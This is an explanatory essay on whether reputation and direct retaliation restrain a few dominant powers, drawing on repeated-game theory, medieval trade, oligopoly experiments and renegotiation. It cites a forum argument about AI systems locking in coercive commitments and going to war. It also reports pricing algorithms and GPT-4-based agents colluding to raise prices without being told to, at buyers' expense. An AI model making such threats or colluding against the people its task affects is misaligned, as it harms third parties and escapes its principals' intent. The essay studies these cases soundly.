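# Reputation as a restraint when only two or three powers dominate

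## How does reputation restrain a power that deals with many others?

In game theory, a player's reputation is what others expect of it because of how it has treated them or third parties. A reputation can restrain a strong player because its audience, those who can observe its conduct, can withdraw something it needs. A state that breaks one treaty may find other governments unwilling to sign the next, and a firm that ruins one supplier may find that the rest ask for payment in advance. Economists have worked out this mechanism mostly for villagers, merchants and online marketplaces, where the audience is large. When only two or three powers remain, hardly anyone is outside a quarrel, and whether the restraint survives depends on which parts of it needed outsiders.

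### The worry about commitment races

The conduct at issue is aggressive commitment, in which a player binds itself to a demand so large that the other side must give in or both lose. The usual example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, he can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to if she cares only about what happens next.

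*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), a post on an online forum for AI safety research, raises a general worry about agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to whether their situation arose from someone's malice. Such agents threaten whenever they expect the victim to yield without retaliating, and they yield to credible threats themselves. Each therefore gains by committing before the other does. The order that matters is what the agents learn about each other rather than when they act, because whoever learns of the other's commitment while still free to choose must adapt to it. This pushes agents to commit early, before thinking much, and two agents who commit in ignorance of each other can lock in a disaster. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies heavily. They use different formulas for a fair split, so one sees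 bullying where the other sees a reasonable request, and when they meet years later they end up at war.

The obvious reply is that an agent with many future counterparts would pay for such conduct in lost dealings. *The Commitment Races problem* concedes a good part of this. Kokotajlo grants that in most ordinary circumstances the stakes are low enough for reputation to dominate, and his example is a child who refuses to hand over lunch money because yielding would invite more bullying. That is the victim's reputation, though, for standing firm. The reply also needs the bully's reputation: bystanders learn how it treats people and keep away, or deal with it on worse terms. (A crowd can reward toughness as well, since a player known never to back down may meet less resistance.)

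Kokotajlo tentatively suggests several reasons why these effects might be weak among advanced AI systems. An AI might make a commitment binding by altering its own code, its threats might be more devastating than human ones, and some AI bullies might be harder to retaliate against. An AI might also not believe that it lives among many powerful agents who would exploit any sign of weakness. The last two reasons concern the audience, and they would also apply to human powers with few equals.

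### Why a future loss can deter a present gain

The basic tool is the repeated game, in which the same players meet repeatedly and can respond to what happened before. The standard example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the version below, the first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
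| You defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a single round, you do better by defecting whatever the other player does, because you get 2 instead of 1 if they cooperate and 0 instead of −1 if they defect. The other player reasons the same way, so both get 0 when both could have had 1.

Suppose the rounds go on indefinitely, and each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. A player who defects today gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now. The later losses are therefore worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) today. Cooperation holds if this sum is at least 1, so δ must be at least one half. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of the theory, gives the general condition for strategies of this kind, which is that the one-time gain must not exceed δ/(1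 − δ) times the loss per round. This multiplier is 9 at δ = 0.9 and 99 at δ = 0.99.

Patience raises δ. Frequent meetings also raise it, because a loss that begins next week weighs more than one that begins in ten years.

Everything described so far is direct reciprocity, in which the wronged party itself punishes the one who wronged it and no audience is necessary. Repetition does not guarantee restraint. Under the folk theorem for repeated games, patient players who observe each other's moves can sustain almost any pattern of payoffs in which each gets more than its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. These patterns can be lopsided as well as fair, and Kokotajlo cites the theorem to support his view that whoever commits first can dominate even a long relationship.

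### How third parties punish a wrong not done to them

Direct reciprocity fails when two parties will not meet again, or will meet too rarely for losing future cooperation to matter. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that cooperation can survive even when people keep changing partners, if defection against one person brings sanctions from others. Kandori calls this community enforcement and considers two cases that differ in what players observe. In one, every player carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, that changes systematically with conduct, and this allows the community to reach any mutually beneficial outcome. In the other, players know only their own experience.

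Surprisingly, the threat of punishment can sustain cooperation even when players don't know whom they are facing. *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) explains how. In each round, everyone plays a prisoner's dilemma with a random partner. They don't learn the partner's identity or hear about other pairs. All players begin by cooperating, and anyone who meets a defection defects against all later partners. One defector therefore causes one partner to defect, those two cause two more to defect, and so on until the original defector starts to meet people who defect against him. The number of defectors can at most double in a round, so the punishment needs at least ten rounds to reach a thousand people. For a sufficiently patient player, that is soon enough to deter defection.

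This design has two weaknesses. The first is that a player who meets a defection early on knows that few others have turned, and may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the spread. The threat of punishment then depends on players who may not want to carry it out. Kandori's answer works only if cooperating with a defector does the cooperator great harm, more than is plausible in a large population. The second weakness is that a single mistake destroys cooperation everywhere.

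Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) fixed much of this by making the punishment milder. In one version, as Pei explains, all players see the same random number after each round, and when it is high enough everyone forgives and starts again. Ellison sets the chance of forgiveness so that a player who has seen no defection is just indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Once defection has begun, one more defector makes less difference than the first did, so a player gains less by slowing the spread and does better to punish. The arrangement also survives small, independent mistakes.

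Wolitzky doubts that cooperation would last in a large anonymous population of real people, some of whom may always defect. If each player has some small fixed chance of being such a person, average payoffs in a large enough population fall almost to the level of universal defection, however patient everyone is, because one more defector hardly changes what the others see. Recognising one's partners is not enough when the population is large relative to the players' patience, because each round reveals only one fact about one person, and the evidence against a defector accumulates too late to deter him. A large population is therefore a strong restraint only if its members talk to each other. Under fairly mild conditions, gossip solves the problem, because information grows along with the population when partners can tell each other what they think of everyone else.

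Modern societies rely on police and courts for serious wrongs, but powers with no court above them have only informal methods, such as punishment that spreads from one party to others. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out in *Sustaining Cooperation* that such punishment can start by accident, and they cite accounts of societies with weak states, including Somalia, where small transgressions set off major feuds.

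### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical case is that of the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century Jewish merchants from the Muslim west who did business across the Mediterranean. A trader in Fustat, now Old Cairo, might send goods to an agent in Palermo, who could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. The traders' letters survive because a synagogue in Fustat stored discarded writings that might contain the name of God.

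The economic historian Avner Greif used these documents to argue that a "coalition" based on reputation kept the agents honest. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, Greif (1989) described how members hired other members and refused to hire any agent who had cheated one of them. In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) explains why even merchants with no part in the quarrel had an interest in refusing. An agent whom nobody else will hire has little to lose by cheating again, so keeping him honest costs more than hiring someone with a good reputation. The argument depends on expectations, because a merchant who thinks that only the victim's close associates will shun the cheat has no reason to shun him.

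In the letters, Abūn ben Sadaqa, a Jerusalem trader accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money, wrote that his correspondent Hayyim was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody in those lands would partner with him. Khallūf ben Mūsā of Palermo sold a colleague's pepper at a low price and later sold his own for more. He shared the gain, though no law required it and he was planning to reduce his dealings with that colleague. Greif infers that he was protecting his reputation among the other traders. His case is stronger evidence than Abūn's because a trader who plans to deal less with a partner has less reason to please him.

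Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reject the coalition in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008), arguing that the traders used both Jewish and Muslim courts and formed associations with outsiders, and that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition at work. They also stress that punishment by a whole group requires much more information than punishment by the victim, since the news must reach everyone quickly and accurately. According to Greif's reply, they suggest that Khallūf simply wanted a smooth end to the partnership, and they point to a later lawsuit. Greif answers that the lawsuit came twelve years afterwards and concerned accounts. The published version of their paper allows that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts. Goldberg (2012) separately studied the merchants' letters, accounts and court testimony,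 and describes them using personal gossip as well as legal mechanisms.

Greif himself accepts that courts mattered, partly because they made cheating public. Scholars still dispute how far the group's punishment replaced the law. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that a trader with a damaged reputation could lose business with people he had not wronged, although that evidence comes from a few letters.

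### How large does the audience have to be?

Reputation restrains a power more when more counterparts would react to its conduct, as a constructed example shows. Suppose a ruthless demand against one party brings a power a one-time gain of 50. From the next round on, each of m counterparts permanently withholds dealings worth 1 a round to the power. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the power loses a present value of 0.9/0.1 = 9 for each counterpart that withdraws, so it does at least as well by refraining if 9m is at least 50. Six counterparts are enough to deter the demand, because the power would lose 54, but one is not, because it would lose only 9.

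The strength of the restraint depends on how much a power's counterparts can withhold, not on how many there are. A single rival whose dealings are worth 10 a round imposes a loss of 90, which is enough to deter the demand on its own. A power facing a hundred counterparts with little to withhold may therefore be less restrained than one facing a single indispensable partner.

The result also depends on assumptions that may not hold for a real audience. In the table, one assumption changes at a time and the gain stays at 50.

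| Change to the example | Loss per counterpart | Counterparts needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 6 |
| Only half of the counterparts hear of it | 4.5 on average | 12 |
| The news takes five extra rounds to arrive | 5.3 | 10 |
| Counterparts return after five rounds | 3.7 | 14 |
| The power is impatient (δ = 0.5) | 1 | 50 |
| The power is very patient (δ = 0.99) | 99 | 1 |

Having more counterparts does not restrain a power any further if it can make its demand on all of them at once. Wolitzky recounts a 1990 result by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston about firms that compete in several identical markets. A firm that cheats does best to cheat in all of them together, so its gain and its punishment grow in the same proportion, and the number of markets does not affect whether cheating is worthwhile. In the example, a power that makes its demand on all m counterparts at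 once gains 50m and loses 9m, so no value of m deters it. Having many counterparts does restrain a power that must target them one or a few at a time, while the others can still respond.

### What a crowd supplies

A power that deals with many others has many witnesses to its conduct, but they restrain it only if they speak. On eBay, strangers trade once and rely on ratings. Researchers studying transactions there from 2006 and 2007 found strong signs that sellers retaliated against bad ratings by giving buyers bad ratings in return, which gave cheated buyers a reason to keep quiet. Wolitzky notes that eBay switched in 2008 to a system in which only sellers receive ratings.

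Reputation leads others to punish a power even though it has not harmed them. The victim of a ruthless demand may be too weak to retaliate, or may already have given up whatever it could have withheld. Those outside the quarrel can still stop dealing with the power.

The presence of many powers also gives each one alternative partners, without which few would keep punishing an offender for long. A Maghribi merchant could refuse to hire a known cheat because another agent was available at no greater cost. When the offender is the only possible partner, anyone who breaks off dealings also loses by it.

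Finally, when many parties enforce a reputation, they can keep doing so after a victim is gone, which matters when a power threatens to destroy whoever refuses its demand. Greif reports that one historian traced the money Abūn was accused of taking to the estate of a Sicilian merchant who had died in Jerusalem. The same historian identified the merchant's son as Hayyim, the correspondent who was ashamed of Abūn's letters. The son could still withdraw his business after his father's death, but Abūn complained that nobody at all would trade with him, which would mean the refusal extended well beyond one family.

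## Can two or three rivals restrain each other without an audience?

Two dominant powers have no audience to judge them, but each can still retaliate against the other, which is called direct reciprocity. Economists have studied this most closely in oligopolies, markets with only a few sellers. The sellers all earn more if everyone keeps prices high, yet each gains by undercutting the rest. When they keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate, economists call it tacit collusion. It tends to be easiest between two firms, so it is the best evidence that powers can restrain one another when only a few remain.

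### How patient do the rivals have to be?

In 1971 the economist James Friedman proved a version of the folk theorem that suits this case. In the equilibrium of a single round, no player can do better by changing only its own move. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than this equilibrium does, by threatening to go back to the equilibrium for ever as soon as anyone departs from that outcome. The threat is credible because, once everyone has gone back, no player gains by acting differently on its own.

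How much patience this takes depends on the number of players. Suppose n identical firms sell the same product and all buyers go to the cheapest. In this classic case of price competition, as Orland (2025) describes it, firms that meet only once should charge no more than their costs and earn nothing, but firms that meet repeatedly can collude. Let M be the profit a monopolist would earn in a round. If all n firms charge the monopoly price, each earns M/n in every round, which is worth M/(n(1 − δ)) in total. A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole market and earns almost M, but then earns nothing in any later round. Holding back is therefore at least as profitable if M/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ M, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

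The table gives this threshold for several numbers of firms. It also gives the threshold for firms that choose how much to produce and face a price that falls as total output rises.

| Number of firms | Lowest δ, firms that set prices | Lowest δ, firms that set quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

With two price-setting firms, a cheat takes one extra share of the market today and loses one share in every later round. With ten firms, it takes nine extra shares and still loses one a round, so later rounds have to be worth nine times as much to it to deter cheating. This requirement rises more slowly with the number of firms when they set quantities, because a cheat cannot take the whole market. The punishment is also milder, since firms that go back to competing still make some profit. *Why Factors Facilitating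 Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) gives the quantity-setting figures for two, four and six firms. The other two figures follow from the same calculation, which assumes that price falls in a straight line as output rises.

A discount factor above the threshold makes restraint possible but not certain. If every firm expects the others to compete, competing is also an equilibrium, however patient they are. The argument also assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. In a known final round, no punishment can follow, so nobody has a reason to hold back. Firms therefore have nothing to lose by competing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People in experiments often hold back even when they know how many rounds remain, so the theory cannot fully explain their behavior.

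### Catching and punishing a cheat

Suppose you and one rival have each resolved to keep prices high, and your sales suddenly fall while total demand stays steady. Your rival must have offered someone a discount. With four rivals, you would know that somebody had cheated, but you might not know who.

Early experiments suggest that how well rivals can see each other matters. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* (Horstmann, 2016) puts the results of older studies on a common scale, where 0 is the price in the single-round equilibrium and 1 is the price that maximises the firms' joint profit. In the price-setting duopolies that Fouraker and Siegel ran in 1963, players reached 0.41 when they had full information and 0.15 when they could not observe everything their rival did. Markets with three firms reached only 0.04 and 0.02 respectively, so better information made little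 difference there.

Punishment is simpler between two as well. A retaliatory price cut hurts everyone in the market, including a third firm that did nothing wrong, and each of the wronged firms may prefer to leave the cost of retaliating to the other. Kandori's anonymous players had a similar reluctance to punish. A duopolist has nobody to leave it to and no bystander to hurt. (Two rivals who observe each other poorly can still start a price war by mistake.)

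Horstmann's own experiment found less restraint when rivals could respond faster, even though a cheat should then have less time to enjoy its gain. In one version, players chose simultaneously, round by round, with no time limit. In the other, they could change their price or output at any moment, and the market updated faster than a person can react. Choices in the round-by-round version were 9 to 11 percentage points closer to the collusive outcome, and the result held for both price-setting and quantity-setting firms. The versions differed in several ways, including the number of repetitions, so the cause is unclear. Still, the result counts against assuming that quick retaliation will produce restraint on its own.

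### What people do in laboratory markets

In a typical experiment, participants act as firms and earn real money in proportion to their profits. The best-known conclusion is in the title of Huck, Normann and Oechssler's *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004). In that experiment, fixed groups of two to five firms chose quantities over 25 rounds. Their average scores on Horstmann's scale were 0.40 with two firms, 0.03 with three, 0.07 with four and −0.11 with five, the last being more competitive than the single-round equilibrium. The experiment had only six to eight markets of each size.

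Much of the effect comes from meeting the same rival again. In Orzen's 2008 study of price-setting duopolies, fixed pairs reached 0.35 on the same scale, compared with 0.11 for players whose rival changed at random.

Most researchers accept that two firms collude more than three. Horstmann compared ten experiments and found duopolies 26 to 35 percentage points more collusive than three-firm markets, depending on the measure. The difference between three and four firms is less certain, and his thesis found none in either the older experiments or his own. Two years later, *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) reported that collusion falls at each step from two to three to four firms, based on a review of earlier studies and two new experiments with 368 participants. The well-supported finding is discouraging for a world of two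 or three powers, because most of the restraint disappears when a third firm arrives.

In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) asked how far communication can offset the effect of having more firms in a market. Their 168 students set prices between 0 and 100 for a product that cost nothing to make, and the firm with the lowest price sold to all 300 simulated buyers. Groups stayed together for at least 20 rounds, after which each round had a 5/6 chance of being followed by another. In most sessions, the firms could not communicate in the first part, but in the second part the same firms could exchange non-binding typed messages for a minute before each round.

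| Number of firms | Average selling price without messages | Average selling price with messages | Chance of returning to 100 in the next round after a price below 99 (with messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 19% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 9% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 4% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 1% |

If the discount factor is the 5/6 chance of another round, collusion was theoretically possible with up to six firms. Without messages, only the duopolies kept prices far above cost, and even they reached about half of the maximum and hardly ever charged 99 or 100. The six-firm threshold is therefore a poor guide to how much restraint people achieve without communicating.

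Messages raised prices in all 24 markets, and most with four firms, where the average price rose by 75. Players could use them to settle on a price and reassure each other, but agreements were still hard to repair. The last column of the table shows that once a price had dropped, even duopolies usually failed to get it back to 100 in the next round, and groups of eight almost never did.

Firms continued to benefit from talking after they could no longer do it. Six more four-firm groups could exchange messages in the first part but not in the second. Their average price in the second part was 67, though the groups varied a good deal, compared with 6 for four-firm groups that had not yet talked. Practice does not explain the difference, because groups that never talked also ended at about 6. If rival powers behave in the same way, a period of open contact could create expectations that last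 after the contact stops.

Fonseca, Li and Normann found that when firms set quantities instead, two firms again colluded more easily than four or six if they could not exchange messages. When they could, the number of firms made no significant difference. Together, the two studies suggest that much of the advantage of having only two firms is that they can collude without talking.

### Does restraint grow over a long relationship?

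Most of these experiments last 20 to 50 rounds, but superpowers may face each other for decades. Friedman, Huck and colleagues ran quantity-setting markets for 1,200 rounds. Firms competed fiercely for the first 50 rounds, then kept cutting their output until duopolies were almost fully collusive and three-firm markets were much of the way there. They did this even though cheating was more tempting than in most earlier experiments.

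Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, repeated the test in a more standard market with either two or four firms. Each round lasted four seconds. Players did not know the formula for their profits, but they could see how many rounds remained and, after each round, what every firm had produced and earned. The average duopoly profit rose from 729 a round in the first 50 rounds to 1,135 in the last 400. The single-round equilibrium profit was 1,089, and the joint maximum was 1,225.

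Three of the six duopolies behind that average sustained the joint maximum, and the other three settled near the single-round equilibrium, where each firm does the best it can against the other's output. None of the six four-firm markets became permanently collusive. One came close around round 800 but then slid back, and the general decline in output stopped after about 600 rounds.

Two rivals in a long relationship therefore have a good chance of learning restraint, but in this small sample the chance was no better than one in two, even after 1,200 rounds. The conditions also favoured learning, since mistakes did little harm, all conduct was visible and each player had hundreds of chances to try again. A real power may have only a handful of serious confrontations to learn from.

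### Is it the number of rivals or what they stand to gain?

Adding a firm to an ordinary market changes how much each firm gains from cheating and loses afterwards. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, separated the effect of these incentives from the effect of the number of firms in an experiment with 360 participants and 20 rounds. In the standard design, a firm's profit depends on the total output of the others. Their alternative used the average output instead, which let them keep the rewards for colluding and for cheating the same with two, three or four firms.

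They measured output relative to the single-round equilibrium, so a figure below 1 indicates restraint. In the standard design, duopolies averaged 1.02 and four-firm markets 1.30. Two firms were more restrained than four, as in earlier studies, but mainly because the four produced well above the equilibrium. With equal incentives, the averages were 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 for two, three and four firms, and the differences were not statistically significant. Changing the labels on the options had a larger effect than changing the number of firms.

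Duopolies did differ in that their choices varied more. They chose close to the collusive outcome in 5.8 of the 20 rounds, compared with 4.1 for three firms and 3.0 for four. They also chose well above the equilibrium more often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

In a revision of the paper, Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2022) attribute the usual advantage of small groups to incentives or salience (how much an option stands out), not to easier coordination. But their experiment lasted only twenty rounds, and duopolies in the long markets took several hundred rounds to learn to collude, so it doesn't rule out that small numbers help people coordinate over a longer period.

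Two powers may not restrain each other just because no other rivals are left. Two firms in an ordinary market hold back because each already has half of the profit and can gain only the other half. Two powers competing for a prize that one of them could keep for good would have very different incentives.

### Real cartels and pricing software

Cartels seem at first to conflict with the results of laboratory experiments. Davies and Olczak (2008) infer from the European Commission's merger decisions that it regarded only duopolies of fairly equal size as prone to tacit collusion, and they find the same pattern in experiments. Yet the prosecuted cartels in their sample had six members on average, often of very different sizes.

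Fonseca and his co-authors' explanation is that forming a cartel is illegal and risky, so firms have a reason to do it only if talking adds enough to what they can earn without it. Two firms that already keep prices high without talking have little to gain from a secret meeting. Researchers also see only the cartels that authorities catch. The number of firms in known cartels is therefore weak evidence against the view that two rivals find restraint easiest, although it shows that larger groups can manage it when they talk.

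Pricing software offers a test of whether restraint depends on human habits such as loyalty or a sense of fairness. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which simple algorithms set prices and learned by trial and error. The algorithms were not told to collude and could not communicate. Pairs usually ended up charging more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually raised their prices again. Prices were lower with three or four algorithms, but still above the competitive level. The algorithms learned over a very large number of rounds, in a market that never changed.

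Assad, Clark, Ershov and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices. Profit margins rose by about 9 per cent after adoption, but only at stations with a competitor nearby, which suggests that the software changed how stations competed and did not simply make each one better at pricing. In local markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all had adopted. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers could not inspect the software.

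Large language models, AI systems that generate text and follow written instructions, have produced similar behaviour much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let agents built mainly on GPT-4 set prices in simulated markets. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude, and the researchers found signs that avoiding price wars was part of the reason. Small, apparently harmless changes to the wording of the instructions changed how high prices went. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models may behave differently. Still, this sensitivity to wording suggests that restraint between such agents can depend on phrases their owners chose for other reasons.

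### Does it help to meet in several arenas?

Two powers rarely compete over only one thing. They may trade with each other, build weapons against each other and seek the same allies, and a wrong in one arena can bring retaliation in another. Bernheim and Whinston's 1990 analysis showed that linking markets gains firms nothing when the markets are identical but can help when they differ.

A constructed example shows why. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, losing 1 in every later round is equivalent to losing 9 today. Suppose that in one arena a power gains 10 at once by cheating but then loses 3 a round to retaliation, which is equivalent to losing 27 today. The power has a good reason to behave there, since the loss exceeds the gain by 17. In a second arena, it gains 30 by cheating and again loses the equivalent of 27 to retaliation, so it will cheat.

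Now suppose the rival answers any cheating by retaliating in both arenas. If the power cheats at all, it does best to cheat in both, but it would then gain 40 and lose 54, so it cheats in neither. The surplus deterrence in the first arena makes up for the shortfall in the second. If both arenas were like the second, the power would gain 60 and lose 54 by cheating in both, and linking them would not deter it.

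Linking can also reduce cooperation, because if a misunderstanding in one arena sets off retaliation in both, the rivals lose the cooperation they could have sustained in the first arena alone.

Horstmann argues that contact in several markets also helps firms that are forbidden to talk, because it lets them signal more efficiently through their prices. A firm might raise its price in one town to invite its rival to follow, risking only its sales there. He concludes that stopping firms from charging different prices in different places might reduce collusion. For powers, the equivalent of raising the price in one town would be a small unilateral concession in a minor dispute.

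### What does not carry over from firms to powers

In all of these markets, someone else pays for the firms' restraint. When Fonseca and Normann's duopolies held back, their simulated buyers paid about 50 for a product that cost nothing to make, and about 94 once the firms could talk. The buyers could not object, organise or go elsewhere. Two powers that have learned to leave each other alone may be no gentler towards weaker parties, and may find it easiest to reach an arrangement at those parties' expense.

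The experiments also made a fair outcome easy to identify. The firms were identical and sold the same product, and in the price-setting markets one price, 100, stood out as best for everyone. Even so, most groups that could not exchange messages failed to settle on it. Powers that divide influence or territory may have no such obvious solution, and Friedman's theorem does not identify one. Kokotajlo's two AI systems went to war because they lacked one.

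Finally, firms in these models cannot destroy each other. At worst, a price-setting firm earns nothing for a while or for ever, and it can still cut its price in the next round. The threshold of one half for two firms depends on this ability to retaliate. If one power can remove the other in a single move, it faces no later loss from that rival, and no amount of patience will make it hold back.

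## When does punishment between two rivals fail, and does a third power help?

A power deters its rival from cheating only if it notices the cheating, is willing to punish it, can hurt the cheater, and survives to do so. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Misread signals

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied cartels in which demand is uncertain and each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output. A low price may mean that a rival has produced too much, or only that demand fell. The firms can still limit their output if they compete for a fixed number of rounds whenever the price falls below a set level, then return to restraint. If the punishment is long enough, nobody cheats, so weak demand sets off every price war. The firms can work this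 out but have to fight anyway, because a firm that expected its rivals to excuse a low price would start cheating.

A constructed example shows how much the players lose this way. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. With δ at 0.9, cooperation without any mistakes is worth 10 to each player. Both players see the same alarm, which goes off in 10 per cent of rounds when both cooperate and in 80 per cent when one cheats. Cheating gains 1 at once, so to deter it, the extra risk of punishment must reduce the present value of the cheat's expected later payoffs by at least 1.

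| Rounds of mutual defection after an alarm | Expected cost of cheating | Value of the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 1.89 | 7.3 |
| For ever | 3.32 | 5.3 |

Two rounds of punishment are enough to deter cheating, and longer punishment only reduces the players' payoffs further. Under permanent punishment, the threat in Friedman's theorem, the players lose nearly half of what they could have had. No punishment works if the alarm doesn't reliably distinguish cheating from cooperation. If cheating raised the chance of an alarm only from 10 to 30 per cent, the cheat would lose 0.95 even from permanent defection, which is less than it gains by cheating.

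Matters are worse when one player sees an alarm that the other does not. Suppose both play tit for tat, each copying what it believes the other did last. If one wrongly thinks that the other defected, it retaliates, and the two take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts the cycle. Each then averages 0.5 a round instead of 1.

The usual remedy is to overlook some apparent offences. With these payoffs, a player loses 2 whenever the other defects instead of cooperating, and a loss of 2 in the next round is worth 1.8 today. Cheating gains only 1, so retaliating with a probability of 5/9 is enough to deter it. Each player can therefore overlook up to four in nine apparent offences, chosen at random, and a feud that began by mistake soon ends. Overlooking more than that would make cheating profitable.

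Better information can make forgiveness unnecessary. Garrod and Olczak (2014), in *Collusion under Private Monitoring with Asymmetric Capacity Constraints*, consider firms that see only their own sales and prices. These firms can detect all cheating if demand fluctuates little enough, but if it fluctuates more, they cannot avoid occasional price wars. Two powers could reduce the same problem without a third party by making their conduct easier to interpret, for instance by announcing military exercises in advance. Forgiveness also requires a victim that can wait and see, and a power that might not survive a real attack is much less able to treat an alarm as false.

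### Punishments that both sides would rather skip

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that players who can talk would carry out a punishment that hurts them both. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 a round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 3 and the victim gets −1. Suppose the players threaten permanent defection. After one of them cheats, carrying out the threat would give each of them 0 a round when they could still have 2, so either might suggest forgetting the offence. They thought cooperation was possible before, and one offence gives them no reason to change their minds. But a player who foresees this will keep cheating and apologising.

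They propose a punishment that benefits the victim. For a set number of rounds, the cheat has to cooperate while the victim defects. The victim earns 3 instead of 2 in each of these rounds, so it has no reason to skip the punishment, and the cheat earns −1. Both then go back to cooperating.

The cheat accepts this penance because refusing is worse. At δ = 0.9, mutual cooperation is worth 20 from the round in which it resumes, or 18 one round earlier, so a single round of penance leaves the cheat with −1 + 18 = 17. If it defects instead, it gets 0 now and faces the same penance in the next round, for a total of 0.9 × 17 = 15.3. The penance also deters cheating in the first place, because the cheat gains 1 immediately but loses 3 a round later, or 2.7 when discounted. In this game the arrangement works for any δ of at least one third, so it requires no more patience than the threat of permanent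 defection.

Farrell and Maskin call such an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof, meaning that at no point would both sides gain by switching to another stage of it. Between two powers, the penance might be reparations or a one-sided concession, large enough that the victim would rather collect it than carry on as if nothing had happened.

The remedy works less well in some other games. In a market where firms set prices, the cheating firm can undercut any fixed price that earns the victim money, so the victim has to vary its price unpredictably. Farrell and Maskin calculate that two patient firms can then share the full monopoly profit only if each gets almost a third of it. Firms that set quantities need only a little more than a ninth each. A firm with a smaller share has too little to lose, and its rival cannot push that firm's profit any lower without earning less than before.

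Kokotajlo uses the folk theorem to argue that whoever commits first can dominate a long relationship. But if the two sides can renegotiate after an offence, some of the most lopsided arrangements can no longer be enforced, at least in price-setting and quantity-setting markets. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, renegotiation rules out none of the outcomes that give each player more than its minmax payoff.

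Renegotiation can also rule out almost all cooperation. In a version of stone, scissors, paper that Farrell and Maskin analyse, the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0 and a tie gives both 0. The players could average one half each by taking turns winning, whereas random play gives them a third each. But any play that keeps one player's payoff low also keeps the other's low, so no punishment rewards the punisher, and only random play survives renegotiation.

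Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and repaired it with slightly more demanding conditions. The arithmetic for the prisoner's dilemma does not rely on that step. How much renegotiation rules out also depends on how one models the talks. Farrell and Maskin also propose a stricter test, under which an agreement that passes the weak test still fails if the players would drop it for a better one that passes the weak test. In some games, no agreement passes the stricter test. In the model of *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, acceptable outcomes always exist.

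Laboratory evidence suggests that the worry about rivals forgiving each other too readily is easy to overstate. In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, duopolists could talk before every round, yet they seldom went straight back to the top price after a cut. Talking also raised their prices, although ready forgiveness should have encouraged them to undercut each other. Real rivals may find it harder to forgive than the theory assumes.

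Renegotiation is also a problem in large populations. Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, describe a population in which partners can leave each other at any time and nobody can look up a stranger's past. A victim cannot push a cheat below the value of a new partnership, because the cheat can leave. A cheat still loses something by leaving if every new partnership starts small and grows slowly. But each new pair would rather skip the slow start, and if every pair did so, a cheat would lose nothing by moving on. Ghosh and Ray find that the slow start survives if enough people are habitual cheats, because new partners then want to test each other first. Two powers with no alternative partner have one advantage over such a population, because a cheat cannot go elsewhere and its victim can demand more from it.

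### Rivals of unequal strength

The penance works only if the victim can punish a rival that refuses it. *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2003) studies price-setting firms that can each supply only a limited amount. A capacity limit reduces what a firm can gain by cheating, but also what it can take from a rival that cheats.

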